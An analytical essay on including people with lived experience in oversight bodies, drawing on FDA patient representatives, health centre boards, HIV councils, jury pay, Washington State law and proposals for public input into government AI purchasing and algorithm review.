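Critics say patients' judgement suffers because drug companies fund many of the groups they belong to. Kanter and Mankowitz traced the affiliations of 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives, who speak for the general public. At 38% of meetings, at least one of these people was active in an advocacy organisation that had received money from a drug company that year. At 10.7% of meetings (about 25), the donors included the company whose product the committee was reviewing. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers treated an organisation as unfunded if they could not identify its donors.

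The FDA's screening is better at catching personal interests, such as shares in a company, than ties to groups that the company funds. Its 2016 draft guidance classes an active role in such a group as an "appearance issue", which the agency can waive. It has never published these waivers. The section on such ties makes up about 2% of the disclosure form, and its instructions do not explicitly mention organisations. Representatives often took part in meetings without publicly disclosing their links to company-funded groups.

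The selection criteria may add to the problem, because a person who knows the treatments for a disease and can speak for others who have it is quite likely to run a patient group. About half of the patient representatives with an affiliation held a senior leadership position. Kanter and Mankowitz cite estimates that 68% of patient organisations, and 83% of the largest ones, take money from industry. This is close to Táíwò's point that the people who get into the room differ systematically from those who don't.

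Defenders of the programme can reasonably reply that scientists on the same committees have direct financial ties to industry more often than patients do, and that nobody proposes to remove all the scientists. Kanter and Mankowitz also did not test whether a representative's ties affected any vote. A donation to a charity is usually a weaker motive than a personal fee, though it may not be for directors of the 12% of patient organisations that get more than half their income from industry.

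Excluding everyone whose group takes industry money would rule out most organised patients. A narrower rule could bar people from voting on a product if its maker funds their organisation. On these figures, that rule would have affected about one meeting in ten.

The other charge is that people with a fatal disease are desperate and may support any drug that offers hope, whatever the evidence. The standard example is eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which destroys muscle. A patient organisation brought hundreds of patients, carers and other supporters to the FDA committee's meeting on the drug. The committee voted 7 to 3 against approval because the evidence of benefit was too weak, but the head of the FDA's drug centre disagreed and the agency approved it. Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, objected that listening to patients about what matters to them did not mean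 approving drugs based on uncorroborated stories.

The eteplirsen case is a poor argument against giving patients seats. The crowd spoke from the audience, the committee resisted the pressure, and an official inside the agency overrode the committee. If patient pressure caused the approval, it could have done so even if no patient had ever joined a committee. The Federation of American Scientists presents the case as a warning but still recommends a patient representative on every committee that reviews medical products.

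Patients may also be right to accept risks that other people would refuse. Suppose a drug has a 5% chance of killing the person who takes it and a 20% chance of giving them five extra years, an average gain of one year. Someone with two years to live loses about five weeks on average from the risk of death, while someone with forty years to live loses two years, so the drug is worth taking only for the first person. A healthy scientist could easily misjudge how that choice looks to a dying person.

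But the calculation depends on the 20% being accurate, and wanting a drug to work is not evidence that it does. Rand and Eisenkraft Klein (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Patient Input at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?*, describe a tension between asking members to judge clinical evidence and having them listen to personal experience. A committee can reduce this tension by asking separately how likely the drug is to work and how much risk would be worth taking if it does. Patients have special authority only on the second question.

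### Boards with a patient majority

An FDA committee has one patient among about 15 members, and the committee's vote is advisory. Two other American arrangements give patients many more seats on bodies that make decisions.

| Body | Seats for patients | What the body controls |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug committee | Usually one, with a vote | Advice to the FDA |
| FDA device panel | A representative without a vote | Advice to the FDA |
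| Community health centre board | At least 51% | The centre's services, hours, budget and choice of director |
| HIV planning council | At least 33% | Priorities for spending federal money on local HIV services |

Community health centres that qualify for federal support are nonprofit clinics that treat people whether or not they can pay. *Governance Excellence through Consumer Voice* (Strautman, 2020), a doctoral project on improving their boards, reports that there were 1,457 of them in 2020. The model came out of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty in the 1960s, which encouraged poor communities to help run services.

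*Chapter 20* of the federal Health Resources and Services Administration's compliance manual requires a health centre's board to have 9 to 25 members, at least 51% of whom must be patients of the centre. As a group, these patient members must represent the centre's patients in characteristics such as race, ethnicity and sex. The other members must represent the community and have relevant expertise. Older federal guidance, *III. Governance*, adds that a centre funded only to serve a particular population, such as homeless people or farmworkers, must draw its patient majority from that population unless it has a waiver. Arnstein would have put such a board near the top of her ladder of citizen participation, since its patients can outvote the other members.

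In *Who governs federally qualified health centers?* (2013), the health policy researcher Brad Wright used four years of federal data to divide board members into people who were not patients, patients who resembled the typical patient, and patients who did not. Only a minority of members were typical patients. Interviews with 30 board members confirmed that patients on the boards were considerably better off than the centres' other patients. Strautman, citing Wright's research, puts typical patients at 26.5% of all board members. If every board obeyed the 51% rule, at most about half of the patient members were typical.

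This may not be a breach of the rules, although Strautman considers it one. The characteristics the manual lists are race, ethnicity and sex, while Wright found a gap in social and economic position. A board could match its patients on all three listed characteristics and still consist mostly of teachers and managers. Strautman also reports that a quarter of the board members in a later study had joined the board before they became patients of the centre.

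Giving patients a majority of board seats seems to have had little measurable effect on whom the centres help. Wright and Ricketts found in *When patients govern* that the share of patients on the board did not predict how much unpaid care a centre provided relative to its federal grant, but the number of uninsured people who came to it did. Having patients on the executive committee, the smaller group that handles much of a board's business, had a small effect. Strautman describes a similar result for services that help people reach care, such as transport. Patients had limited influence over these services as ordinary board members and significantly more on the executive committee, where they were less likely to sit.

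Wright and Martin (2014) offer a possible explanation in *Mission, Margin, and the Role of Consumer Governance in Decision-Making*, based on interviews with 30 board members from 16 centres in 14 states. The members praised patients for telling the board about service quality and community needs, but criticised them for lacking professional skills and objectivity. Wright and Martin concluded that directors and staff appeared to have more influence over decisions than the board did. Even a majority on the board has little power if staff decide which choices it votes on.

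These findings don't prove that patient majorities are useless. Every centre must have a patient majority, so the researchers could only compare boards with somewhat different proportions of patients. Unpaid care may also be the wrong thing to measure. A centre can't treat many more uninsured people without more money, whoever is on the board, and members who aren't patients probably want to treat them too. Patients might have had more effect on opening hours or on how receptionists speak to people, which Wright and Ricketts did not study.

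### A third of the seats for service users

HIV planning councils set priorities for money that the federal Ryan White programme gives to cities with many cases of HIV. An area receives the money only if its chief elected official, typically a mayor, sets up a council. The U.S. Code requires the council's membership to reflect the demographics of local people with HIV. According to Planning CHATT, a training project for the councils, the original 1990 law called for members with HIV but didn't fix a number. An amendment in 2000 required service users to make up "not less than 33 percent of the council".

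Those service users must also be "unaligned", meaning they can't be officers, employees or consultants of an organisation that the programme funds. This is stricter than the FDA's treatment of patient groups. A person who helps run an HIV clinic may sit on the council, but does not count towards the third of seats reserved for service users. The rule matters because clinics compete for the money the council distributes.

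As a side effect, funded organisations hire some of the unaligned members, who then lose that status, according to slides from an assessment of the councils, *Planning Council/Planning Body Assessment Webinar*. The slides also list a perception that other members hold most of the power, and an assumption that service users can't make sound decisions about increasingly complex services. With a third of the seats, unaligned members can keep an issue on the agenda, but they need allies to win a vote.

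There is less evidence on what the councils achieve than there is for health centres, and most of it is the opinions of people involved in the councils. A stronger test would compare spending before and after the 2000 amendment in cities that had to add many service users and in cities that already had enough. If service users have real influence, spending should have changed more in the first group.

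### From drugs to algorithms

Some hospitals now involve patients in reviewing AI. Stanford Health Policy's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* describes a panel of 14 patients who help Stanford Health Care assess the ethics of its AI tools. They receive basic training in AI and discuss the tools in monthly focus groups, using simple explanations of how each one works. Ethicists analyse the transcripts and use them, along with the views of clinicians and developers, to write recommendations for the hospital's leaders.

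Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who helped develop the programme, writes that after a year it had produced useful advice without delaying assessments. She adds that people who have spent a lot of time in the hospital can point out problems in the routines where staff are introducing AI. This is encouraging, especially since none of the eight internal review boards that Hadley and colleagues described had a seat for a patient. But it is the judgment of someone who runs the programme. The patients also do not write or vote on the recommendations, so an ethicist who misunderstood them could leave out their main objection.

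Patients would not necessarily have more power at the federal level. The FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, and patient representatives on its device panels have no vote.

People usually know when they have taken a drug, so someone who gets a headache after starting a new pill can suspect the pill. But an automated decision can affect people without their knowing, as Lenhart points out. A benefit applicant in Amsterdam could describe an investigator's visit without knowing that a score of 0.57 had led to it. That person would still be an expert on the investigation, but could not report that the algorithm had gone wrong. Similarly, a hospital patient may not know that software moved her down a list. Someone has to tell people that a tool was used on them before they can tell an oversight body about it.

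AIDS patients also had leverage that most decision subjects lack. A trial fails if nobody enrols, so researchers had a practical reason to negotiate, and activists won influence partly for this reason. If the shoplifter stays away from his bail hearing, the court can still score him, and he adds another missed date to his record. A defendants' representative would therefore have to get influence from the rules of the oversight body.

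Patients and medical researchers largely share the goal of finding a treatment that works. *Building models, building capacity*, a review of participatory machine learning for HIV prevention, argues that health care suits participation because its organisations have incentives to improve patients' health and its staff deal with patients in person. In a bail court, the defendant, the victim and the prosecutor may disagree about what an algorithm is supposed to achieve, so better communication will settle fewer of their disputes than in medicine.

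Industry money would probably cause a different problem in the oversight of algorithms than it does in medicine. Drug companies support patient groups because both often want approval. A company that sells a bail tool has little reason to fund an organisation of former defendants, many of whom would like the tool abolished. It might still pay a friendlier group to speak for former defendants, so an oversight body would need to ask where a member's organisation gets its money.

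The activists' knowledge of trial data is easier to apply to algorithms than anything in the record of patients' votes. They knew that participants were lying to get into trials and breaking the rules once enrolled, which nobody could have learned from the researchers' spreadsheets. Court records have similar faults, such as listing missed hearings without the reasons. A former defendant can warn the designers about this if they invite him before they choose the features.

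## Why is it hard to recruit and keep such members?

An oversight body that wants a former defendant to help choose features must first find one who is able and willing to take part. Even after targeted recruiting, only 14.6% of respondents in the 2022 bail survey had attended a bail hearing. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warned that oversight bodies with such members may not be easy to assemble.

### What a lottery would find

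One way to choose a panel is sortition, or drawing its members by lot from the population. If 14.6% of local people had attended a bail hearing, the chance that none of a panel's nine members had attended one would be 0.854 to the power of nine, or about 24%. The panel would therefore include at least one person with that experience about 76% of the time, but three or more only about 13% of the time.

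That is probably too hopeful. The survey oversampled people with experience of the courts, and its share included relatives, victims and lawyers as well as defendants. If one in five of those who had attended a hearing did so as the defendant, defendants would make up about 3% of the population.

| Share of the population with the experience | Chance of at least one on a panel of nine | Chance of at least three | Panel size needed for a 90% chance of at least one |
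|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6% | 76% | 13% | 15 |
| 3% | 24% | 0.2% | 76 |

So a lottery among the whole population is a poor way to find defendants, although it may be a good way to learn what the public thinks. Reserving a seat for someone with the stated experience guarantees them a place, but the body still has to find them. If one in 20 people accepts an invitation, a body that writes to the general public would need to send about 2,000 letters to find three former defendants. A court that writes to people on its own list of past cases would need about 60. The body could still draw names from that list by lot, which would stop officials from picking their favourites.

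Without a list, the same few people tend to serve. Steele, Strachan and colleagues (2026), in *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research*, describe British patient panels as dominated by "frequent flyers", who are available, articulate and usually from majority groups. Even a meeting about involving the public can attract few members of the public. *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health* describes a workshop for a Canadian project on predicting diabetes, where 6 of the 30 people present were patients or carers and 15 were from the project's own team or its funder.

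### People who don't know an algorithm judged them

Only 6.7% of the bail survey's respondents, about 22 people, had heard of COMPAS, the tool the researchers based their scenario on. More than twice as many had been to a bail hearing. Many of those hearings may have been in courts that don't use COMPAS, so the figures can't show how many people had been scored without knowing it. But they suggest that a notice asking for "people affected by risk assessment algorithms" would attract few replies.

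Recruiters would do better to ask people about the decision than about the software, because a defendant knows whether a judge kept him in jail even if nobody mentioned a score. An agency could also put the invitation in its decision letter, next to a sentence saying that it used an algorithm. This would reach people whether the decision went for or against them, and it would give them information they ought to have anyway.

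### Does pay change who serves?

King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, recognises unpaid work as an obstacle. It notes that regular, meaningful involvement takes residents a lot of time, and that people in the most affected communities often have the least to spare. The county also found that it could not legally pay some groups, and began drafting changes to the law.

The best evidence on whether money helps comes from juries. The National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, put the average fee for a first day of jury service in state courts at $16.61. The average maximum was $27.31, about a fifth of the typical daily income in those states.

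In March 2022, San Francisco raised jury pay from $15 to $100 a day for jurors on low to moderate incomes who would otherwise have been excused for financial hardship. *Be The Jury* (2023), by the San Francisco Treasurer's Financial Justice Project, reported that 84% of participants said they could not have served without the money. Their median household income was $38,000, compared with $121,826 in the area, and 60% identified as people of colour.

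The participants' low incomes are weak evidence, because the programme was open only to people with low incomes. The 84% figure is more useful, although people who have just received a payment have some reason to praise it. According to the San Francisco Treasurer, participants made up 9% of jurors on the city's criminal trials. If participants judged their own circumstances correctly, between 7% and 8% of these jurors served because of the stipend, an average of nearly one person per twelve-person jury.

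California then planned a larger pilot. The Judicial Council of California's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes a two-year program in seven courts that raised juror pay from $15 to $100 a day and nearly doubled the mileage rate. Payment still began on the second day. Someone who earns $160 a day and gets no paid leave would have lost $740 in income over a five-day trial under the old rates and $400 under the new ones. Many people still could not afford to lose $400.

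In May 2025 the governor proposed cutting the pilot's funding to help close a budget deficit. At least four counties responded by suspending the pilot (Daily Journal, *Effort to raise juror pay and diversify panels faces first setback*, 2025), and the legislature formally ended it in June. *Juror Compensation Effects on Diversity and Participation* (Hamilton, Novitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore had to rely on the limited data collected by then. San Francisco's own programme had helped more than 4,000 people to serve by May 2025, but its funding was also temporary and secure only until the end of that year, according to the San Francisco Treasurer's *San Francisco’s Be The Jury Program Celebrates Three Years and 4,000 Participants* (2025).

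Juries are an imperfect guide to oversight boards. Courts summon jurors, so jury pay only has to keep financial hardship from excusing them, whereas a board has to persuade people to apply and then to return every month for years. Pay alone probably wouldn't persuade them, but a board that doesn't pay loses most people who earn by the hour.

### Washington's stipend

Washington State has gone further than most governments in treating participation as work. Its Office of Equity completed a report in August 2024 on the barriers that discourage people from taking part in state policymaking. The legislature had also ordered the office to write a toolkit for public bodies on recruiting people with lived experience, preparing them for the work and helping them claim their pay.

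The office says the state's pay law, Senate Bill 5793, requires the government to pay members of certain working groups if they have low incomes or direct experience of the subject. But under the law itself, agencies "may" pay such members, and only if funding is available and nobody else is paying them to attend. An agency with a tight budget can therefore invite people with lived experience without paying them.

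The Washington State Legislature's *2E2SHB 1541*, which also deals with who must sit on public bodies, provides for a stipend of up to $200 a day for members who qualify. It requires those bodies to report how many members qualified for the stipend, asked for it and received it. If only two of ten eligible members ask, the others may not know about the stipend or may worry about claiming it. The agency is at fault if eight ask and only two receive it. Since October 2026, the Office of Equity has had to analyse these reports every year and recommend ways to lower the barriers.

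Paying members well would cost little. At $200 a day, two members who each spent 24 days a year on meetings and preparation would receive $9,600 in total, far less than Amsterdam paid Deloitte for its work on Smart Check.

A stipend can reduce a claimant's benefits, so she may have good reason not to ask for one. Suppose her benefit falls by 55 cents for every dollar she receives. She keeps $90 of a $200 stipend, and must explain an irregular payment to the office whose algorithm she is reviewing. If the benefit has a fixed income limit, one payment could cost her more in lost benefits than it is worth. A legislature can solve this by telling benefit offices to ignore the stipend. Until it does, the oversight body should calculate the effect for each member before paying anything, and let her take only her travel and childcare costs if that leaves her better off.

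### What a member risks

A routine background check could keep people with convictions off a bail panel, much as the law keeps most of them off American juries. But without a check, members may not be allowed to see every document, as in Bedfordshire. A sensible check would look for risks that matter to the job, such as a finding of perjury, which mattered in the dispute over Joel Castón, or a record of misusing personal data. A ten-year-old drug conviction usually doesn't matter, and it may be how a member learned about bail.

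A content moderator who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be legally unable to describe her employer's review instructions, which are what an oversight body most needs to hear about. A regulator with the power to demand evidence could override the agreement, but a voluntary board can only ask the company to waive it. The board should ask in writing before she says anything, because its own promise wouldn't protect her if the company sued.

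Fear of retaliation is hard to measure because the people it deters are not counted. Moderators in precarious jobs, for example, were missing from Blackwell's workshops. If a man on probation criticises an officer at a meeting, that officer may later report on whether he has kept to his conditions. He would need the kind of protection that Amsterdam's old rules gave benefit recipients on the city's Participation Council. He would be safer still if the agency under review neither appointed nor paid him, and if he could give some of his evidence in private.

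Members with lived experience may also have to talk about the worst events of their lives. Adam Clausen answered questions about prison at one federal sentencing hearing, but a member who is asked such questions every month has a harder job than a fellow member who is a statistician. Most reviews don't need the whole story. A chair who wants to know why people miss court dates can ask when the letter came and what it said. Members can also decide in advance what they are willing to discuss, and write down the painful parts once.

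### Training, pairs and fixed terms

Steele and colleagues argue that the dense academic documents given to patient panels stop people without scientific training from having any real influence. An oversight body's papers are likely to be just as dense. A body that expects its members to write their own glossaries, as the AIDS activist Mark Harrington did, will keep only those with his stamina and education. Jaiswal, Ma and Lebouché (2025), drawing on work with patients on a health chatbot called MARVIN, recommend involving patients early and continuously, paying them fairly and sharing decisions with them. Early involvement also makes the technical language easier, because members learn the terms as the project introduces them instead of having to catch up with people who have used them for a year.

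Training can also make members less typical of the people they came from, as it did with the AIDS activists. A fixed term limits both this and how out of date a member's experience can become. If the term is too short, though, members leave just as they begin to follow the arguments. Staggered three-year terms, like those of the federal sentencing advisers, seem a reasonable compromise.

Many members won't serve a full three-year term. They move, find work with different hours, or get tired of losing votes. Suppose each member has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. A body with one lived-experience member then has only a 51% chance of keeping that person for the full term. A body with two has a 76% chance of keeping at least one, provided they leave for unrelated reasons. This is another argument for appointing people in pairs. If one of them misses a meeting, the other can still be there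 as someone who has been through the decision.

Pairing members won't help if both leave because of something the body did, for example ignoring their advice. Members also have to leave when a scheme closes. In April 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds medical research in England, opened a contract for a national centre to coordinate public involvement. According to *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience* (Lammons, Wallis and colleagues, 2026), it ended the arrangement in January 2026 with little explanation. Anyone who had turned down other work to join such a scheme would hesitate to join another.

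### Organised people and aggrieved people

An advocacy group is the quickest place to look for members. It knows who has been subject to the decision, and it may already have trained some of them to speak in public. However, people who join such groups are unusual in that they are organised and often have a grievance.

The effect can be large. Suppose a welfare office uses an algorithm on 1,000 claimants and wrongly refuses 100 of them. If 20% of those 100 join a claimants' group, but only 2% of the other claimants do, the group will have 20 members who were wrongly refused and 18 who were not. More than half of the group will have been wrongly refused, compared with a tenth of all claimants. A board that recruited from the group could easily conclude that the algorithm was wrong most of the time.

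This imbalance is useful for some purposes. A board that wants to know how an algorithm fails should talk to people it has failed, and the group's 20 members could save the board months of searching. But they can't tell the board how often the failure happens, or whether most claimants would accept it in return for a faster decision.

Recruiting through services such as public defenders' offices, food banks and benefits offices reaches a wider range of people, including claimants and defendants who have never been to a campaign meeting. But staff may recommend people who are polite to them, and a claimant may not feel free to refuse an invitation from the office that pays her rent. An independent organisation could avoid both problems by drawing names at random from the office's records and sending the invitations itself, so that the office never learns who said no.

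I would not expect any single route to be enough, and a body with two seats need not choose between them.

 

A claimants' group could nominate one member and the random draw could supply the other. If the two disagreed about how well the algorithm worked, the board could check their claims against the office's data.

### Can a language model supply the experience?

Some researchers have proposed addressing the shortage of people by simulating them. HTN's *AI-simulated PPIE panels using large language models* (July 2025) described Panelyze, a system that uses language models to play the members of a patient panel. PPIE stands for patient and public involvement and engagement, the British term for consulting patients about research. Andrew Steele, a volunteer at NHS Golden Jubilee, a hospital near Glasgow, developed the system.

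In the system Steele and colleagues describe, a researcher uploads the proposal that a human panel would read. The software generates imaginary patients from census figures, and starts again if the imaginary panel's make-up differs from the local population by more than 10%. The researcher can edit any of these patients, including the life story that supplies their "lived experience". A model then writes a discussion of 3,000 to 5,000 words between them, led by an imaginary professional. Another model scores the proposal out of 100 against national standards for public involvement.

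Steele's team tried this on CAPRIE-2, a proposed ten-year heart trial, which scored 79. The simulated patients' criticisms were that clinic visits would cost working people their pay, that the drug name "clopidogrel" was less familiar than aspirin, and that the proposal had no patient advisory group. These points are sensible and would help a research team that had missed them, but an experienced trial manager could also have made them.

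The team presents Panelyze as an addition to human panels, not a replacement. It has used the system on about ten proposals but published the results of only one, and it accepts that nobody has yet properly tested whether the characters are a reasonable proxy for real people. In its early comparisons, simulated and human panels agreed on the main issues, but each raised topics the other missed, and the topics that only the humans raised matter most for an oversight body.

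Lammons and colleagues reject simulated experience. They call it a category error to treat a model's output as a stand-in for lived experience, because the model produces text from patterns in its training data and has not lived through anything. They agree with Steele's team that marginalised patients are missing from panels, but blame a lack of trust, time, money and power, none of which a simulation changes. They also argue that researchers are supposed to learn from disagreement with the real people they involve, and that a polished transcript lets them skip that disagreement.

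Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Steele's team built the product, and three of the four people who wrote the reply work in patient involvement, a job Panelyze also simulates. The critics have a strong case about stake and representation, because an imaginary defendant can't lose his home and no group of defendants can choose or remove him. Their claim that even a much better model could never replace people is weaker when the only purpose is to find faults. If simulated panels repeatedly found the same faults as human panels, the argument that people are needed for their knowledge would be much weaker, but the published comparisons don't show such a match.

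Letting researchers write the life stories also creates a problem. A welfare official who edits an imaginary claimant could make her too willing to accept AI, and then treat that willingness as her own opinion. British non-claimants also overestimated how willing real claimants were to accept AI.

*Lost in translation* (King and Hopson, 2026), a test of how models describe real patients, gives further reason for caution. In June 2026, King and Hopson asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot three questions each about a survey of hospital inpatients in England. All four got the main statistics broadly right, but they were less faithful to patients' written comments and least consistent about differences between groups of patients. One answer included apparent quotations from patients that were not in the source.

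Twelve answers are a small sample, and newer models may do better. The patients' original comments were not public, so the systems worked from other people's summaries. But the systems did worst on individual accounts and the experiences of particular groups, which a lived-experience member is there to provide. A board that uses a model to summarise testimony should therefore let the people who testified check the summary.

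Language models can still help real members take part. Lammons and colleagues support using them for translation, captions and other help with access, as long as everyone at the meeting consents. For other uses, they suggest that if a person could answer the question from experience, at least one such person should be asked. A bail panel could reasonably have a model turn the tool's manual into plain English before the first meeting. The panel would still need a former defendant to explain that the jail had kept his phone, because a model could only provide that detail if somebody had already written it down.

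## How many seats should there be, and with what powers?

A former defendant on an oversight body may be one of fifteen members, or may be allowed to speak but not vote. Two American designs take nearly opposite approaches to these questions. Washington State guarantees at least three seats, but only on a narrow class of temporary bodies. Lenhart's proposal of June 2026 would bring decision subjects into the federal offices that buy AI systems and help write standards for them, without guaranteeing them a number of seats or a vote.

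### Three seats in Washington State

Washington State passed the Nothing About Us Without Us Act in 2024, by 83 votes to 14 in the House and 40 to 9 in the Senate, according to the legislature's *Final Bill Report 2E2SHB 1541* (2024). The name comes from the disability rights movement. The state's Developmental Disabilities Council recalls in *“Nothing About Us Without Us” Act* that people with disabilities had complained that officials made decisions about their services without them.

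The law applies to bodies created since 1 January 2025. At least three members of each must come from an underrepresented population and have direct lived experience of the issue under review, which means direct personal experience of it. But the Washington State Legislature's *Membership of Statutory Entities* (2024) defines the bodies narrowly. A task force, work group or advisory committee has to meet all of these conditions:

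- it is temporary;
- the legislature created it by law;
- it must report to the legislature;
- its purpose is to examine an issue that directly and tangibly affects a particular underrepresented population.

The Act exempts committees made up entirely of legislators. Its definition also leaves out permanent boards and any body that a governor, agency or city sets up on its own authority. The Act would therefore not cover a permanent police ethics panel, a sentencing commission or a company's internal review board.

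The Act defines an underrepresented population as one at higher risk of disenfranchisement because of factors such as unemployment, high housing costs, poor access to health care or isolation by language. The definition also covers other barriers that keep people out of policymaking, so a former defendant would probably qualify for a task force on bail. A probation officer would not qualify through experience of hearings alone. The Act therefore favours people subject to decisions over those who carry them out. It is unclear whether relatives qualify, since a jailed man's mother has direct experience of how detention affects a family, but perhaps not of bail.

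If a body has to add members to reach three, the added members must have votes. This guarantee doesn't mention members who already count towards the three, so a legislature could create a task force with three qualifying members and make all their seats advisory. Under the Act, officials also choose the members. Most of these officials must consult certain state organisations first, but the people affected can't elect or remove members.

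The Act's preamble states that people with direct lived experience are "best equipped to find solutions", which is more than the evidence supports. The residents of Flint, for example, needed a laboratory to prove what they had noticed. It is easier to defend three seats by arguing only that such people notice things others miss.

### Has anyone complied?

When a covered body finishes its work, it must report how many members had direct lived experience and how their participation affected its conduct and results. Those members must help lead the analysis. This rule is sensible because staff might otherwise overstate how well they had listened. The members also have a reason to conclude that their time was well spent, but they are the people most likely to know if it was not.

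The state's Office of Equity had to deliver its first evaluation of the law by 31 October 2026. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many bodies have complied. Even an evaluation delivered on time might have contained little data, because bodies report only when they finish their work, and the first evaluation was required to cover only reports that reached the Office before the fiscal year ended in June. Bodies that the legislature administers report to the legislature's own officers, not to the Office. The Act sets no penalty for leaving the seats empty.

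In July 2025 the Washington State Office of Equity opened applications for money that agencies could use to pay community members, and a new working group began advising it on improving its engagement guide, according to the Office's *Strategic Plan 2025*. These measures make compliance easier, but they don't show that agencies have complied. The DDC itself warns that the law's impact depends on how deeply agencies embrace its intent.

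### An AI task force the Act does not reach

The Act does not cover Washington's AI Task Force because the legislature created it in March 2024, more than nine months before the requirement for three seats took effect. The Act might not have covered the task force even if it had been created later, because it examined AI across the whole economy rather than an issue affecting one particular population. Most general AI bodies would fall outside the Act for the same reason, even if their recommendations affected benefit claimants most.

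The law that set up the task force, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024), nearly did the reverse of the Act. It allowed the attorney general to appoint only people with experience in technology policy. A man who had spent three months in jail after a high bail score would have been ineligible unless he had also worked on such policy. The law did reserve three seats for organisations representing communities especially vulnerable to algorithmic bias, and it allowed payment for members in financial hardship.

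The Washington State Office of the Attorney General lists 19 task force members, including four legislators, a police chief, a Microsoft executive and the secretary treasurer of the state's labour council. One of the three community seats went to the technology policy director of the state's American Civil Liberties Union. A senior director at the software company Salesforce represented the LGBTQ+ community. Job titles don't show whether an algorithm has ever refused any of these people a job or a benefit, but the law did not require that experience. The task force also sought some outside views by commissioning a survey of workers' feelings about AI.

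The task force published its final report in July 2026. The law that created it also called for recommendations on an ongoing committee to study emerging technologies. If the legislature creates such a committee, the Act won't cover it, because it won't be temporary. The Act would cover a temporary task force on software that assesses people for disability services. To cover the bodies that matter most for algorithms, the legislature would have to include permanent ones and drop the condition that the issue affect one particular population.

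### Decision subjects in federal purchasing

Lenhart starts with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Federal guidance already directs the GSA to identify the risks of high-impact AI systems, test the systems before awarding a contract and monitor them afterwards. Under Lenhart's plan, people subject to these systems' decisions would advise on each of these steps as special government employees, the status that patient representatives have at the Food and Drug Administration. The GSA would train them in its procedures and in how to avoid feeling intimidated by experts.

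Lenhart would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) involve them. NIST has begun writing "Zero Drafts", early texts that it prepares with outside comment and then submits to international standards bodies. The first two, on testing and documentation, concern AI in general, and Lenhart would wait for drafts on particular uses such as hiring or criminal justice. That restriction is sound, because someone whom hiring software has repeatedly rejected knows a lot about hiring software, but not about documentation for every kind of AI.

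Lenhart compares the questions patients advise on with questions about AI. The table's first two columns follow that comparison, and the last column applies it to a bail tool.

| Patients advise on | Equivalent for an AI system | A question about a bail tool |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk to accept | Acceptable error rates | How many people may a court jail needlessly to prevent one missed hearing? |
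| What counts as an adverse event | What counts as an AI incident, and how people can contest a decision | Is it an incident if a clerk's mistake raises a score and a man spends three days in jail? |
| Which symptoms matter most | Categories of harm and risk | Is losing a job worse than losing a home? |
| How to design a trial | Testing, evaluation and research ethics | May a court try the tool on people without telling them? |
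| Which outcomes to measure | Metrics and benchmarks | Does arriving a day late count as missing court? |
| What a label should state | Disclosures and transparency reports | Should a defendant see his score before the hearing? |

Engineers often answer such questions by default. A developer who counts every absence as a missed hearing has chosen a metric, even if nobody discussed it. The comparison gives decision subjects specific work to do, which most invitations to "engage the community" do not.

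The comparison with medicine is weakest on error rates. A patient who accepts a 5% risk of a serious side effect is mostly deciding for herself, since other patients can refuse the drug. But a former defendant who accepts a 5% error rate accepts it on behalf of strangers, who can't refuse to be scored. One representative's tolerance for error therefore deserves much less weight than it would in medicine, and an agency should find out what many decision subjects think before it sets a rate.

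### What the draft law leaves open

Lenhart also offers Congress a clause for future AI bills. It would require an agency to "develop and implement strategies to solicit the views of decision subjects". The agency would do this partly by encouraging them to join "appropriate" meetings with the companies that develop and use AI systems, and with those who assess or investigate them. The agency would also explore ways to find people with little or no financial interest in the companies that supply the systems.

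An agency could satisfy this wording by inviting one person to one meeting. The clause doesn't set a number of representatives, give them a vote or access to documents, or require the agency to answer them. Lenhart recommends training and an evaluation of how much representatives affect final decisions, but the draft text requires neither.

Lenhart based the clause on the 2012 drug law and deliberately kept it loose to give agencies flexibility. But patients had been advising the drug regulator for about two decades when Congress passed that law, so its wording protected a programme that already worked. GSA would be starting without staff, established practices or a pool of candidates, which would make it more likely to do the minimum.

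The draft's definition of a decision subject, "the person or party to whom the decision applies in a specific context", also needs revision. It excludes the parents and teachers whom Lenhart would recruit to advise on education software, because the software makes decisions about students. It might include a company that an algorithm had refused a loan, since a company can be a party.

Even a perfect clause for federal purchasing would not cover many of the decisions discussed so far, because counties choose bail tools and platforms run their own filters. Lenhart expects some influence to spread, since companies may keep federal practices in their commercial products and state regulators may refer to NIST's standards. That could happen, but it would take a long time to help a defendant in a county court.

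Timing also limits representatives' power. Procurement usually begins after an agency has decided it wants a system. Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch argue in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that too many state leaders ask how they will use AI without first asking whether they should. Representatives who join at the testing stage can help choose between products, but to question the purchase itself, they would need to see the agency's reasons before it invites bids.

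### What three votes are worth

Washington's law raises the question of how much three votes can do. Suppose a board has 15 members and decides by majority, so eight votes win, and its three lived-experience members always vote together. They are decisive if switching all three of their votes would change the result.

The three-member bloc decides the vote when five, six or seven of the other twelve members agree with it. With four or fewer, its side loses anyway, and with eight or more, its side wins without it. If the other twelve vote by tossing coins, there are 4,096 equally likely patterns of votes, and the bloc is decisive in 2,508 of them, or 61%.

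Treating the other twelve members' votes as coin tosses is generous to the bloc with lived experience. Its members matter most when they see something the others don't, and in those cases most of the others will start out against them. If each of the twelve has only a 20% chance of siding with them, the bloc is decisive about 7% of the time.

| Lived-experience votes | Decisive if the others toss coins | Decisive if each of the others has a 20% chance of agreeing |
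|---|---|---|
| 1 of 15 | 21% | 0.9% |
| 3 of 15 | 61% | 7% |
| 5 of 15 | 89% | 32% |
| 8 of 15 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 of 9 | 78% | 34% |
| 3 of 19 | 55% | 3% |
| Any number of advisory seats | 0% | 0% |

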